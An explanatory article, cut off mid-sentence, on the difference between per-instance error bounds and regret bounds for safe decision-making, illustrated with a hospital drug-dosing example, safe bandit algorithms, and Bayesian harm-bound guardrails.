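# Per-instance error bounds and regret bounds for safe decisions: what each guarantees and what it does not

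## Decisions, failures and the parts of a safety guarantee

A safety guarantee for a decision procedure is a mathematical statement that limits how often, or how badly, the procedure can go wrong if certain assumptions hold. Researchers in statistics, control theory and machine learning have proved many such guarantees, for problems ranging from steering robots to choosing medical treatments. Two common kinds, per-instance error bounds and regret bounds, are easy to confuse.

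A *per-instance bound* is an upper limit on the probability of an unsafe action at a single decision. A *regret bound* is an upper limit on how much more loss a procedure accumulates over a sequence of decisions than a reference policy would have on the same sequence. Neither bound follows from the other, so a procedure that has both needs two arguments. *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* (2025), for instance, presents a rule for choosing between running a test and relying on a prediction. It uses one argument to show that the rule is safe and another to limit its regret.

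### A hospital that sets 10,000 doses

Suppose a hospital uses software to set drug doses. The software reads each patient's weight, kidney function and other medicines, and returns a dose. The information about the patient is the *case*, the dose is the *action*, and the rule that turns cases into actions is the *decision procedure*. The rule may be fixed or may learn during use. The number of doses the software sets, here 10,000, is the *horizon*, written T.

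*Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2023) uses nearly the same example. A doctor looks at a patient's history and vital signs, picks a treatment, sees the outcome, and repeats this for T rounds. The paper adds that the doctor never sees what the other treatments would have done, which matters for any procedure that learns.

More modest software already exists. *A clinical decision support system promotes the appropriate use of drugs* describes systems that warn a pharmacist when a dose is too high for the patient's kidneys. In one comparison, the dosing error rate was 33% with the warnings and 49% without them.

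An *unsafe action* in the example is a dose outside the patient's safe range. Someone has to define that range before anyone can prove anything about it, and clinicians do not all define it the same way. According to *A modified Delphi to define drug dosing errors in pediatric critical care*, there is no globally accepted definition of a dosing error. Over the study's three rounds, 44 Canadian intensive care clinicians reached consensus on 23 of 30 proposed error thresholds. They also agreed that an overdose counts as an error even if a colleague catches it in time. In the running example, every patient has a known best dose, and the hospital has set the safe range from 5 mg below that dose to 5 mg above it.

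The procedure can also *abstain*, declining to set a dose and sending the case to a pharmacist. Abstention prevents unsafe actions but takes up the pharmacist's time, and a procedure that always abstains is safe but useless because it never sets a dose. A low count of unsafe actions therefore means little without the procedure's other results. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (2026) tested language models on questions about over-the-counter medicines. Qwen2.5-14B and GPT-5.6-terra approved unsafe doses at almost the same rate, 14.0% and 14.9%, but Qwen was better at rejecting unsafe doses, while GPT-5.6-terra was better at recognising questions that did not contain enough information to decide.

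Classifying actions only as safe or unsafe is sometimes too coarse. *Incidence and Severity of Prescribing Errors in Parenteral Nutrition for Pediatric Inpatients*, a study of intravenous feeding in a children's intensive care unit, found 14 dosing errors. Most would have put the dose less than 10% above the accepted range, but one would have given a child 43% too much potassium chloride. Counting errors treats these the same. A *loss*, a number that measures how bad an action was, can distinguish them. In the running example, the loss is the distance in milligrams between the dose given and the best dose.

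### Failure rates and failure probabilities

Those 14 errors came from 3,012 orders, a *failure rate* of 0.46%. The failure rate is the share of failures in a sample, while the *failure probability* is the chance that the next order goes wrong, which has to be estimated. The study gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.22% to 0.71%, a range of values for the probability that fit the sample reasonably well. A hospital with 10,000 doses to set would expect about 22 errors at the low end of that range and about 71 at the high end.

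The same reasoning applies to tests of AI systems. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger, unseen population of questions, so the test score only estimates the average score over that population. We learn even less from a single decision. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) point out that in the real world we see whether a catastrophe happened, but not how probable it was. If a patient recovers after a dose that had a one-in-fifty chance of killing them, the hospital records a success.

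A failure probability also depends on which cases the system faces. Healey, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Insulin-on-board in Large Language Model Advice about Pediatric Hyperglycemia*, wrote 120 questions in the voice of someone caring for a diabetic child with high blood sugar. They counted the answers that recommended immediate insulin without an adequate warning about insulin still active from an earlier dose. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 gave such an answer 34.2% of the time, with an interval of 25.8% to 42.5%. When the question mentioned a recent meal or insulin dose, such answers were very rare in all four models tested this way. A failure probability for Opus 5.5 on insulin advice is therefore meaningful only if it specifies which questions people will ask.

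### What a guarantee has to specify

Every guarantee has five parts: the event it limits, the number that limits it, what the probability is taken over, the decisions it covers, and its assumptions. The table lists these parts for two guarantees the hospital might receive, using invented figures. In the regret bound, the *comparator*, or reference policy, is the hospital's old dosing chart.

| Part | A per-instance bound | A regret bound |
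|---|---|---|
| Event | The dose is outside the safe range | Total loss exceeds the chart's total loss by more than 5,000 mg |
| Number | At most 0.1% | At most 5% |
| Probability taken over | The training data, the next patient and the procedure's random choices | The procedure's random choices |
| Decisions covered | Each of the 10,000 doses, taken singly | All 10,000 doses, taken together |
| Assumptions | Patients are independent draws from the population that supplied the training data | Patients may come in any order; no single loss is above 20 mg |

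Small changes to the event or to the decisions covered produce quite different guarantees. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways to formulate a safety requirement for a system that learns by trial and error. Some limit the expected total cost of a run. One, a *whole-run bound*, limits the probability of entering an unsafe state at any point in the run. Others impose a limit at every step. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) gives the example of a maximum dose at each administration, and describes such per-step limits as much harder to satisfy than limits on a total. All of these can be called "safety", so the hospital learns very little from seeing that word in a paper's title.

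People most often skip the third part, which is what the probability is taken over. The hospital has up to three sources of chance: which past patients are in the training data, which patient comes next, and any random choices inside the procedure, such as the random seed used in training. Bian and Barber (2022), in *Training-conditional coverage for distribution-free predictive inference*, show that an average over the first two can hide training sets that yield a bad procedure. Their subject is prediction intervals, but the arithmetic also applies to doses. Suppose a guarantee limits the failure probability to 5%, averaged over training data and next patient. The guarantee holds if 95% of possible training sets yield a procedure that never fails and the other 5% yield one that always fails. If twenty hospitals each trained the software on their own records, about one of them would get every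 dose wrong, and the guarantee would still be true. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024), a textbook on methods for building prediction intervals, likewise notes that ruling this out takes a stronger theorem.

Safety guarantees also depend heavily on their assumptions. In *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026) prove that their algorithm respects a cost limit in every episode of training. They assume a known limit on how far the real system can depart from a prior model of it, and at least one policy that is safe for every system within that limit. They explain that without prior knowledge, nobody can certify any policy as safe. In *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024) derive upper bounds on the probability that a particular action in a particular context causes harm, so that a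 guardrail could reject the action if the bound is too high. Those bounds depend on the true theory of the world being among the theories that the system considers possible from the start.

### Expectation and high probability

An *expectation* is an average over all possible outcomes, weighted by their probability. Suppose the hospital learns that the expected number of unsafe doses in the run of 10,000 is at most 10. A single run could still contain far more than 10, because the bound holds even if 99 runs in 100 contain no unsafe doses and the remaining one contains 1,000.

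A *high-probability* guarantee is instead a bound that holds in most runs. For example, with probability at least 95%, a run contains no more than 10 unsafe doses. The guarantee doesn't limit the number of unsafe doses in the other 5% of runs, where all 10,000 could be unsafe. Which of the two guarantees is preferable depends on how bad the bad runs can get. *Regret Tail Characterization of Optimal Bandit Algorithms with Generic Rewards* (2026) studies the rare runs in which a learning algorithm does far worse than its expected regret would suggest. It uses clinical trials as an example, where one such run could mean inferior treatment for many patients.

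A high-probability guarantee can also apply to an expected value, and then the words "with high probability" are easy to misread. The theorem by Vignola and colleagues limits an *expected* cost with high probability, where the probability is over the randomness of learning and of the models that the algorithm samples. They state that a single run's cost may still exceed the limit.

### Independent draws and arbitrary sequences

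Many guarantees assume that cases are *independent draws from a fixed distribution*. For the hospital, this means each patient is a random pick from one unchanging population, regardless of what happened to earlier patients. A flu season breaks this assumption, and so does a patient who comes back sicker because the last dose was too low.

Other guarantees make no assumption about where the cases come from and must hold for an *arbitrary sequence*, even one chosen by an adversary. Orabona (2019), in *Online Learning*, illustrates this with a guessing game. In each round, an adversary picks a number between 0 and 1, the player guesses it, and the player's loss is the squared difference. If the numbers are independent draws from a distribution that the player knows, the best strategy is always to guess the mean, and the average loss per round is the variance. Without that assumption, statistical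 modelling is no longer safe, because the adversary can change the pattern as soon as the player acts on it.

Foster and Rakhlin note that, without assumptions about the data, nobody can say anything meaningful about the total loss alone. A run of very difficult patients would produce a large loss under any procedure. One can still hope to limit the gap between the procedure's loss and that of a comparator, a reference policy that faced the same patients.

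Real hospitals probably fall between the two. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2011), in *Online Learning*, remark that arguably neither extreme is a reasonable description of the world, and study adversaries with restricted moves. Plaut and colleagues use one such restriction for part of their work: the adversary chooses a distribution for each case instead of the exact case, and the distribution cannot put too much probability on any small set of cases.

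### Average case and worst case

An average over patients can hide a high failure rate in one group. Suppose 100 of the hospital's 10,000 patients are infants, and the procedure gives every infant an unsafe dose and everyone else a safe one. Its failure probability is 1% for a randomly chosen patient but 100% for an infant. The 1% figure supports only a *marginal guarantee*, which holds on average over cases. A *conditional guarantee* holds for each case or type of case, and its strictest form is a worst-case guarantee over patients.

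A guarantee can also be worst-case in one respect and average in another. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) says that an algorithm has vanishing regret if its regret per round goes to zero on all input sequences, which is a worst case over sequences but an average over rounds. Plaut and colleagues object to this standard because it permits any number of mistakes, however severe, as long as the average regret goes to zero.

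Ten doses are enough to see the difference. The table shows the loss in milligrams for the same ten patients under two procedures.

| Procedure | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small errors throughout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| One large error | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |

With small errors throughout, all ten doses are well inside the safe range. With one large error, nine patients receive exactly the best dose and the seventh receives a dose twice as far from it as the safe range allows. The total loss is 10 mg either way. The patients are the same in both rows, so any comparator has the same total loss in each, and the regret is also the same. A limit on the probability of an unsafe dose applies only to the seventh patient's large error. A low limit would make such a dose rare,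 but only a limit of zero would exclude it. The limit would also allow a procedure to miss the best dose by 4 mg every time, for a total loss of 40 mg over the ten patients, because none of those doses would be unsafe.

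## Limits on the chance of an unsafe action at each decision

The per-instance bound that the hospital received limits the chance of an unsafe dose to 0.1% for each patient. The usual symbol for such a limit is δ (delta). A decision procedure satisfies a per-instance bound at level δ if, for every decision t from 1 to T,

P(action t is unsafe) ≤ δ.

The inequality applies to one decision at a time, as do the harm bounds of Bengio and colleagues. It does not determine how the chances of an unsafe action combine over a run of decisions. Two other guarantees cover the whole run. A paper's abstract may describe any of the three guarantees as "safe with high probability".

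| Guarantee | Statement | What δ = 0.001 permits over 10,000 doses |
|---|---|---|
| Per-instance bound | Each dose is unsafe with probability at most δ | Ten unsafe doses on average |
| Whole-run bound | With probability at least 1 − δ, no dose in the run is unsafe | Unsafe doses in one run out of 1,000 |
| Cumulative bound | With probability at least 1 − δ, a running safety total never falls below a set budget | Unsafe doses in every run, if enough good doses come first |

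The rule in *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled* for choosing between a test and a prediction must meet a cumulative bound: with probability at least 1 − δ, the share of wrong diagnoses so far never exceeds a level α. If α is 1%, the first error cannot come before the hundredth patient, because one error among fewer patients would exceed 1%. But after 9,900 correct diagnoses, the procedure could misdiagnose all of the next 100 patients and still meet the bound. A per-instance bound of 1% would limit each of those patients' chance of a wrong diagnosis to 1%.

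### From one dose to 10,000

With δ = 0.001 and T = 10,000, the expected number of unsafe doses is at most 0.001 × 10,000 = 10, whether or not the failures are related. The chance of at least one unsafe dose, however, does depend on how the failures are related. If each dose is unsafe with probability exactly 0.001, independently of the others, that chance passes one half at the 693rd patient and reaches 1 − 0.999^10,000, or about 99.995%, by the last.

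The hospital needs a smaller δ to keep the chance of any unsafe dose to at most 1%. It can calculate one with the *union bound*, or Boole's inequality, which is the rule that the probability of at least one of several events happening is at most the sum of their separate probabilities. For 10,000 doses, the sum stays within 1% if δ is 0.01 / 10,000 = 0.000001, which is a thousand times smaller than before.

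This needs no assumption of independence. Imagine a million equally likely runs of 10,000 doses each. The first dose is unsafe in at most one run, the second in at most one, and so on, so at most 10,000 runs, or 1%, contain an unsafe dose. If two unsafe doses fall in the same run, the total is lower.

The separate limits do not have to be equal. Control engineers use the same inequality to split one limit on a whole trajectory into limits on its individual points. In *Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Online Risk Allocation and Feedback Gain Selection* (2026), these individual limits can take any values whose sum stays within the total. A hospital could likewise allow slightly more risk for patients who are hard to dose and less for everyone else.

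Making the limit on the chance of an unsafe action a thousand times stricter can require only a moderately larger safety margin. *Safety by Design* (Dragazis and Pacchiano, 2026) models a drug whose toxic effect varies randomly from patient to patient. Its rule keeps the expected toxicity below the permitted level by a margin proportional to √(2 ln(1/δ)), where δ is the limit on the chance of an unsafe action. Lowering δ from 0.001 to 0.000001 raises that factor from 3.7 to 5.3, so the margin grows by only 41%. The formula assumes that extreme reactions are about as rare as under a bell curve, or rarer. If they are more common, a one-in-a-million limit computed this way could be badly wrong.

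The union bound can also be far too strict. A robot that has drifted off course is probably still off course a tenth of a second later, so its failures at neighbouring moments largely overlap. *Monte Carlo Motion Planning for Robot Trajectory Optimization Under Uncertainty* (2015) notes that if a planner adds up the collision probabilities at more and more points along a fixed path, the sum goes to infinity, whatever the true risk of the path. If the planner instead treats the points as independent, the estimate goes to 1. According to *Upper and Lower Bounds for End-to-End Risks in Stochastic Robot Navigation* (2021), a planner that relies on such estimates may find no acceptable path even when one exists. *Chance Constraint Tuning for Optimal Power Flow* (2020) reports the same excess caution in power grids, especially where some of the limits always fail together.

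### Runs with no fixed end

Dividing 1% by the number of doses only works if the hospital knows that number. If the software will run indefinitely, any constant limit above zero will eventually add up to more than 1%. The limits therefore have to shrink over time, fast enough that their total never exceeds 1%.

In the simulations in *Safe Linear Stochastic Bandits*, Khezeli and Bitar (2019) limit the chance of an unsafe action at decision t to 6δ/(π²t²). Since 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, these limits add up to exactly δ. If δ is 1%, the chance of an unsafe dose can be at most about one in 160 for the first dose, one in 1.6 million for the hundredth, and one in 16 billion for the ten-thousandth. Later patients therefore get much stronger protection than the first ones, which suits a learning procedure because it has more data by then.

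### Cumulative budgets in bandit problems

Much of the research on these guarantees concerns *bandit problems*, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and sees only the reward of the option it chose. The name comes from slot machines, or one-armed bandits, and the options are called *arms*. The learner has to try unfamiliar arms to find out whether they are good, and some of them will be bad.

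*Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) introduces the problem with a fictional company that wants to experiment with its website but can never afford to earn more than 10% less than usual. The default arm has average reward μ₀, and the company can give up a fraction α of that reward. After t rounds, the learner's budget is the sum of the average rewards of the arms it has chosen, minus (1 − α)μ₀t. With probability at least 1 − δ, the budget must never be negative.

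In the experiments, the default arm has an average reward of 0.5. With α = 0.1, the learner must average at least 0.45 per round, so each use of the default arm adds 0.05 to the budget. An arm with an average reward of 0.4 uses up 0.05, and an arm with an average reward of 0 uses up 0.45, as much as nine rounds of the default arm add.

The simplest method is to play the default arm until the budget can cover all later experiments. Wu and colleagues' own algorithm, Conservative UCB, instead decides each round whether to experiment. It picks the arm with the highest optimistic estimate and plays it if, on a pessimistic estimate, the budget would stay above zero. Otherwise, it plays the default arm. The extra regret from the constraint is roughly proportional to the number of arms divided by αμ₀, so halving the share of revenue the algorithm may give up roughly doubles the extra regret. Wu and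 colleagues also prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case.

*Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* (2026) adds a reserve that lets the budget fall below zero by a set amount. Its requirement applies to expected rewards, as Wu and colleagues' does in this setting, so actual rewards can fall below the required level by chance.

In *An Efficient Pessimistic-Optimistic Algorithm for Stochastic Linear Bandits with General Constraints*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) rank such requirements from loosest to strictest: a limit on the total at the end of the run, a limit on the running total at every round, and a limit on each action. Limiting the running total makes sense for a company's revenue, because a good week can make up for a bad one. It is a poor fit for drug doses, because good doses for some patients don't undo the harm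 a bad dose does to another.

### A limit at every round

Khezeli and Bitar instead require that, at each round, the chosen arm has an expected reward of at least b with probability at least 1 − δ. The learner starts with a baseline arm whose expected reward is known to be at least b₀, which is higher than b. In a clinical trial, an arm could be a mixture of treatments, and the baseline could be the best mixture so far.

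The algorithm explores by mixing a random arm into an arm it already considers safe. It keeps the random share small enough that even the worst arm could not pull the expected reward below b. In the simulation, b was 80% of b₀ and the random share was 22.4%. This method requires actions that can be adjusted in small steps. A hospital can raise a dose by 1 mg, but it cannot always combine two operations in chosen proportions.

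Khezeli and Bitar compared their algorithm with one from *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016), which extends the cumulative budget to cases described by features, such as patient records. Across 250 simulated runs, their algorithm stayed above the limit in every round, while the one with the cumulative budget fell below it early in learning. The stricter guarantee made regret grow faster at first, and the growth slowed only once the algorithm had learned which arms were safe.

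A limit at every round implies a limit on the running total, because if each round has an expected reward of at least b, then t rounds have a total expected reward of at least tb. By the union bound, the limit on the total holds with probability at least 1 − δ if the risk levels of the separate rounds add up to no more than δ. A limit on the total does not imply one at every round, because a surplus from early rounds can offset a later round that falls below b.

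Researchers call these per-round limits *stage-wise* constraints, but the probability attached to them may cover each round separately or the whole run. Khezeli and Bitar's definition applies to each round separately. Pacchiano, Ghavamzadeh and Bartlett (2024), in *Contextual Bandits with Stage-wise Constraints*, require a probability of at least 1 − δ that all rounds in the run meet their cost limits. Moradipari, Thrampoulidis and Alizadeh (2020), in *Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits*, divide δ by four times the number of rounds, T, before building their safety estimates, to keep the chance of an error small over the entire run. Their learner falls back on the baseline in a number of rounds proportional to log T, compared with √T in Khezeli and Bitar's analysis.

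All three papers limit an *expected* reward or cost. A treatment can have an acceptable average effect and still harm some of the people who take it, so Moradipari and colleagues claim too much when they write that with such a constraint, experimentation in a clinical trial "does not cause harm to any single patient's health".

Dragazis and Pacchiano compared their algorithm, which limits the cost that actually occurs in each round, with one that limits only the expected cost. The expected-cost algorithm exceeded the threshold in 24% of rounds at the strictest setting and 13% at the loosest. Their own algorithm exceeded it in 0.02% of rounds at every setting. At that rate, a run of 10,000 rounds would still have about two violations, so the algorithm would not meet a strict whole-run bound.

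### A limit on the whole run

Hou, Tan and Zhong (2023), in *Probably Anytime-Safe Stochastic Combinatorial Semi-Bandits*, require that with probability at least 1 − δ, every choice in the run is safe. In their example, a social media influencer chooses a few advertisements to post each day from a larger pool. Some could lead followers into fraud. The risk of a set of advertisements is the sum of the variances of their rewards, and a set is safe if that sum is below a limit.

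The influencer does not know the variances at the start. The algorithm picks the most promising set. If it cannot yet show that this set is safe, it splits the set into smaller ones that it can show are safe, and the influencer posts these on separate days. Each split loses some reward, but splits become rarer as the estimates improve. Hou and colleagues also ran a standard algorithm that ignores the limit, in a setting where the most rewarding set was unsafe, and it chose unsafe sets almost all the time.

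In an appendix, they explain why they did not settle for a stage-wise constraint with a constant δ. Such a constraint allows about δT violations, which grow in proportion to the length of the run, T. They add that it is easy to satisfy in a long enough run, even for an algorithm that ignores safety at first. The number of trials needed to recognise an unsafe option depends on δ and on how far the option is from the limit, but not on T, so the algorithm will rule out unsafe options before using them δT times.

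The count of δT is correct, but the second argument only works for an average over the run. Suppose the dosing software is certain to give the first ten patients unsafe doses and everyone else safe ones. Over 10,000 patients, the average probability of an unsafe dose is 0.1%, but for each of the first ten it is 100%. A per-instance bound of 0.1% rules this out because it applies to each patient separately. Hou and colleagues describe this part of their argument as not completely rigorous.

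Their theorems also show how much regret stricter safety costs. In the worst case, any algorithm's regret has at least two parts, ignoring constants. One is the ordinary cost of learning, which grows with √T. The other is the cost of checking safety, which is proportional to

ln(1/δ) / (gap)²,

where the gap is the smallest distance between the risk of any set and the limit. This second part cannot exceed T. Tightening δ from 1% to 0.01% doubles it, while halving the gap quadruples it. Options close to the limit are therefore expensive, because the learner needs many observations to tell which side they are on.

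A fixed δ adds only a fixed amount to the regret, however long the run. But Hou and colleagues prove that if δ shrinks exponentially as T grows, regret must grow in proportion to T, so the average loss per round never goes to zero. A learner that had to keep the risk at exactly zero could use only the options known to be safe at the start.

### What a per-instance bound leaves open

A per-instance bound does not limit the size of the harm, since a dose 6 mg from the best one counts the same as one 20 mg away. A hospital that wants to limit larger errors more strictly can ask for several bounds, such as a 0.1% chance of an error above 5 mg and a 0.001% chance of an error above 15 mg.

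The bound also does not limit how failures cluster. The table shows three ways in which 10,000 doses could each have a failure probability of exactly 0.1%.

| Pattern | Expected unsafe doses | Chance of at least one | Average number in runs that have any |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses fail independently | 10 | 99.995% | 10 |
| Doses fail in batches of 100 | 10 | 9.5% | 105 |
| All doses fail together | 10 | 0.1% | 10,000 |

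Doses could fail in batches if, say, a scale gives wrong weights for a day. Independent failures make some harm almost certain, but staff would probably notice the problem and could correct it. If all doses fail together, 999 runs in 1,000 go perfectly and every dose fails in the remaining one. A whole-run bound of 0.1% would rule out the independent and batch patterns but allow the one where all doses fail together. Liu and colleagues similarly complain that earlier whole-run guarantees leave it unclear how often violations occur in the runs where the guarantee fails.

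Finally, a procedure that always abstains satisfies the bound but is useless. In Dragazis and Pacchiano's model, a dose of zero is always safe, but software that gave only zero doses would learn nothing about how patients respond. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Sampled*, testing every patient makes every diagnosis correct but is very expensive. The paper therefore also counts how many more tests the procedure orders than a reference policy that already knows how symptoms relate to the disease. Safe bandit algorithms have the same weakness. Khezeli and Bitar note that always playing the baseline arm is safe, but that its regret probably grows in proportion to T. *Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) points out that cumulative budgets can also allow a regret of order αT against the best policy.

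How quickly a safe procedure can become useful depends partly on where it starts. Pacchiano and colleagues assume that the learner knows one safe action from the beginning, since it has to respect the cost limit from the first round. Their regret bound contains the factor

1 + (1 − r₀) / (τ − c₀),

where r₀ and c₀ are the reward and cost of that action, τ is the cost limit, and the highest possible reward is 1. For a safe action with a reward of 0.5 and a cost 0.1 below the limit, the factor is 6. If the cost is only 0.01 below the limit, the factor is 51, because the learner has much less room to try anything else.

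## Per-instance harm bounds from Bayesian reasoning

A safe bandit algorithm starts from an action known to be safe and learns about the others by trying them, which is a bad plan if a single trial could do serious harm. The guardrail that Bengio and colleagues propose limits the risk in advance, without requiring the true model of the world. From many possible models, it uses the most pessimistic one that still fits the data reasonably well.

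They explain the idea with a committee. Each member has a theory of the world, all the theories fit the data equally well, and one member is right, but nobody knows which. If the members vote, the majority may overrule the one who is right. If the committee instead adopts its members' highest estimate of harm, that estimate can't be lower than the correct one. But then a single member with an absurd theory could block every action, so the committee needs a rule for dismissing members that almost never dismisses the one who is right.

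### Theories and their weights

A *theory* here assigns a probability to everything the system might observe and a probability of harm to every action the system might take. Each theory starts with a weight, its *prior probability*, and the weights add up to 1. When data arrive, Bayes' rule multiplies each weight by the probability the theory gave to those data, then rescales the weights to add up to 1 again. The rescaled weight is the theory's *posterior probability*.

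Suppose the hospital is considering a higher dose for patients with weak kidneys, and has three theories about how well these patients tolerate the drug. The theories predict different rates of a warning sign in blood tests at the current dose, so the hospital can compare them without giving anyone the higher dose.

| Theory | Prior | Warning sign at the current dose | Harm from the higher dose |
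|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Moderate | 30% | 20% | 1% |
| Severe | 20% | 40% | 10% |

Ten patients on the current dose have the blood test, and one shows the warning sign. The weights become 68.6% for the mild theory, 28.5% for the moderate one and 2.9% for the severe one.

If the patients are independent draws from a fixed distribution and the true theory starts with a weight above zero, its weight approaches 100% as more patients are observed. For example, if the mild theory is true, observing 100 patients typically multiplies its odds against the moderate theory by about 39.

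For independent data, Bengio and colleagues multiply each theory's posterior by its harm probability and pick the theory with the highest product. They prove that, after enough data, the harm probability under this theory is at least as high as the true one. This is because once the true theory has the largest posterior, another theory can have a higher product only if its harm probability is higher. After ten patients, the severe theory narrowly has the highest product, so the estimate for the higher dose is 10%. But the theorem doesn't specify how much data is enough, so the hospital can't tell whether ten patients suffice.

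### Why the true theory keeps some weight

When patients are not independent draws, the weight of the true theory may never approach 100%, but it is unlikely to fall very far. Bengio and colleagues base their general bound on this fact, which takes a few lines to derive.

Write w for the prior of the true theory and wₜ for its posterior after t observations. When a new observation z arrives, Bayes' rule gives

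1/wₜ₊₁ = (1/wₜ) × m(z)/p(z).

Let p(z) be the probability that the true theory assigns to z, and let m(z) be the average of the probabilities that all the theories assign to z, weighted by their posteriors. The observation z occurs with probability p(z) because the theory is true, so the expected value of m(z)/p(z) is the sum of p(z) × m(z)/p(z) over all possible observations. The p(z) cancels, leaving the sum of m(z), which is at most 1 because m is a probability distribution. Therefore 1/wₜ does not rise on average.

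Bengio and colleagues compare 1/wₜ to the price of a stock that never rises on average. Suppose someone buys the stock and plans to sell if the price ever reaches 20 times what they paid. If the chance of that were above one in 20, they would make money on average, which is impossible with such a stock. The general rule, Ville's inequality, is that the chance of ever reaching 1/δ times the starting price is at most δ. For the true theory, this means that

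with probability at least 1 − δ, wₜ never falls below δw.

For example, if the severe theory is true, its weight has at most a 5% chance of ever falling below 1%, which is 5% of its 20% prior. The bound holds over an unlimited number of observations, however they depend on one another.

In general, this limit cannot be improved much. Suppose the true theory assigns the first observation probability δ, a rival theory assigns it probability 1, and the two theories agree about everything afterwards. This observation occurs with probability δ. When it does, if the true theory had a small prior w, its weight drops to roughly δw and stays there.

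### The highest plausible risk

The guardrail can now dismiss theories with little risk of dismissing the true one. It ranks the theories by posterior weight and calls a theory *plausible* if its weight is at least a fraction c of the combined weight of itself and every theory ranked above it. That combined weight is never more than 1, so any theory with a weight of at least c is plausible. If c is smaller than δw, the true theory therefore stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − δ. Whenever it is plausible,

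true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any plausible theory.

With probability at least 1 − δ, this holds at every step and for every action the system might consider.

The hospital doesn't know which theory is true, so it uses the smallest prior, 20%. For δ = 5%, the cutoff c must be below 0.05 × 0.20 = 1%, and the hospital chooses 0.9%. Suppose one of the next ten patients also shows the warning sign.

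| | After 10 patients | After 20 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Weight of the mild theory | 68.6% | 77.4% |
| Weight of the moderate theory | 28.5% | 22.3% |
| Weight of the severe theory | 2.9% | 0.3% |
| Plausible theories | All three | Mild and moderate |
| Average harm probability | 0.64% | 0.33% |
| Highest plausible harm probability | 10% | 1% |

If the hospital rejects any dose with an estimated risk above 2%, a guardrail that uses the average would approve the higher dose after 10 patients. If the severe theory is true, that dose carries a 10% risk of harm. A guardrail that uses the highest plausible risk would not approve it until 20 patients had taken the blood test.

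There is a 5% chance that the data mislead the hospital into dropping the true theory, in which case the 2% limit may fail for every patient. At any single decision, the chance that the guardrail approves a dose that then does harm is therefore at most 7%. To reach the 0.1% in the hospital's per-instance bound, both numbers would have to be much smaller, and a smaller δ requires a lower cutoff, which keeps more pessimistic theories under consideration for longer.

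Bengio and colleagues also give a simpler bound that needs no set of plausible theories. It is the highest product of a theory's posterior and its harm probability, divided by δw. In the example, the bound is 29% after 10 patients and 22% after 20. In other cases it can exceed 100%.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested these ideas on a simulated bandit problem with 10 arms. Each arm has ten yes-or-no features that the agent can see, and its average reward is the number of its features that appear on a hidden list. Each of the 1,024 possible lists is a theory. An episode lasts up to 25 steps, but if a single reward exceeds a threshold, the bandit explodes and the episode ends. The most rewarding arms are therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

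They ran 10,000 episodes with each of four guardrails and several limits on the estimated harm. If a guardrail rejected every arm, the episode ended.

| Guardrail | Estimate of harm | Result |
|---|---|---|
| True theory | The actual probability | Almost no deaths at strict limits, many at a limit of 10% |
| Average | The average over all theories | No deaths at strict limits, frequent deaths at looser ones |
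| Highest product | The theory with the highest posterior times harm | Very cautious, although the data were not independent |
| Plausible set | The highest plausible probability | Depends strongly on the cutoff |

The guardrail that used the true theory still allowed many deaths at the 10% limit because small risks accumulate. As Bengio and colleagues point out, if every action has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of dying within 25 steps is 1 − 0.9²⁵, or about 93%.

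With a cutoff near 1, the plausible-set guardrail kept few theories, rarely rejected an arm and often let the agent die. The extra risk increased reward until, at the 10% limit and high cutoffs, the agent began to die too early to collect it. With a cutoff near 0, the guardrail rejected almost every arm, so the agent rarely died but earned little reward. At cutoffs in between, the guardrail performed much like the average, sometimes with both more deaths and less reward.

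The theorem gives a guarantee only for the smallest, most cautious cutoffs in this range. Each of the 1,024 lists had the same prior, so a 95% guarantee requires a cutoff below 0.05/1,024, or about 0.00005. Above about 0.001, the theorem guarantees nothing. At large cutoffs, the estimate was still at least as high as the true risk far more often than the theorem guarantees. But when an arm had a 50% chance of exploding, the guardrail with a large cutoff usually underestimated the risk. The good overall record came from safer arms, where an underestimate matters less.

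### Imitating someone who is safe

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) uses a similar set of plausible theories but doesn't need anyone to define harm. Its learner imitates a *demonstrator*, such as an experienced pharmacist, and the theories are models of what the demonstrator would do. If the demonstrator rarely causes disasters, an imitator that behaves similarly should rarely cause them too.

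At each step, the imitator looks at every plausible model and gives each action the *lowest* probability that any of them gives it. These lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator uses the remainder to ask the demonstrator. Here is how it would choose a dose with three plausible models of the pharmacist:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C | Imitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
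| 10 mg | 60% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 15 mg | 40% | 50% | 30% | 30% |
| 20 mg | 0% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| Ask the pharmacist | – | – | – | 20% |

The imitator never gives 20 mg on its own, because two plausible models rule it out. As long as the true model is plausible, the imitator is no more likely than the pharmacist to take any given action on its own. By the same argument as before, the true model stays plausible forever with probability at least 1 − c/w, where c is the cutoff and w is the true model's prior.

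An imitator that always asked would be perfectly faithful and save nobody any work, so Cohen and colleagues also limit the asking. If θₜ is the probability of asking at step t, the expected sum of θₜ³ over an infinite run is at most

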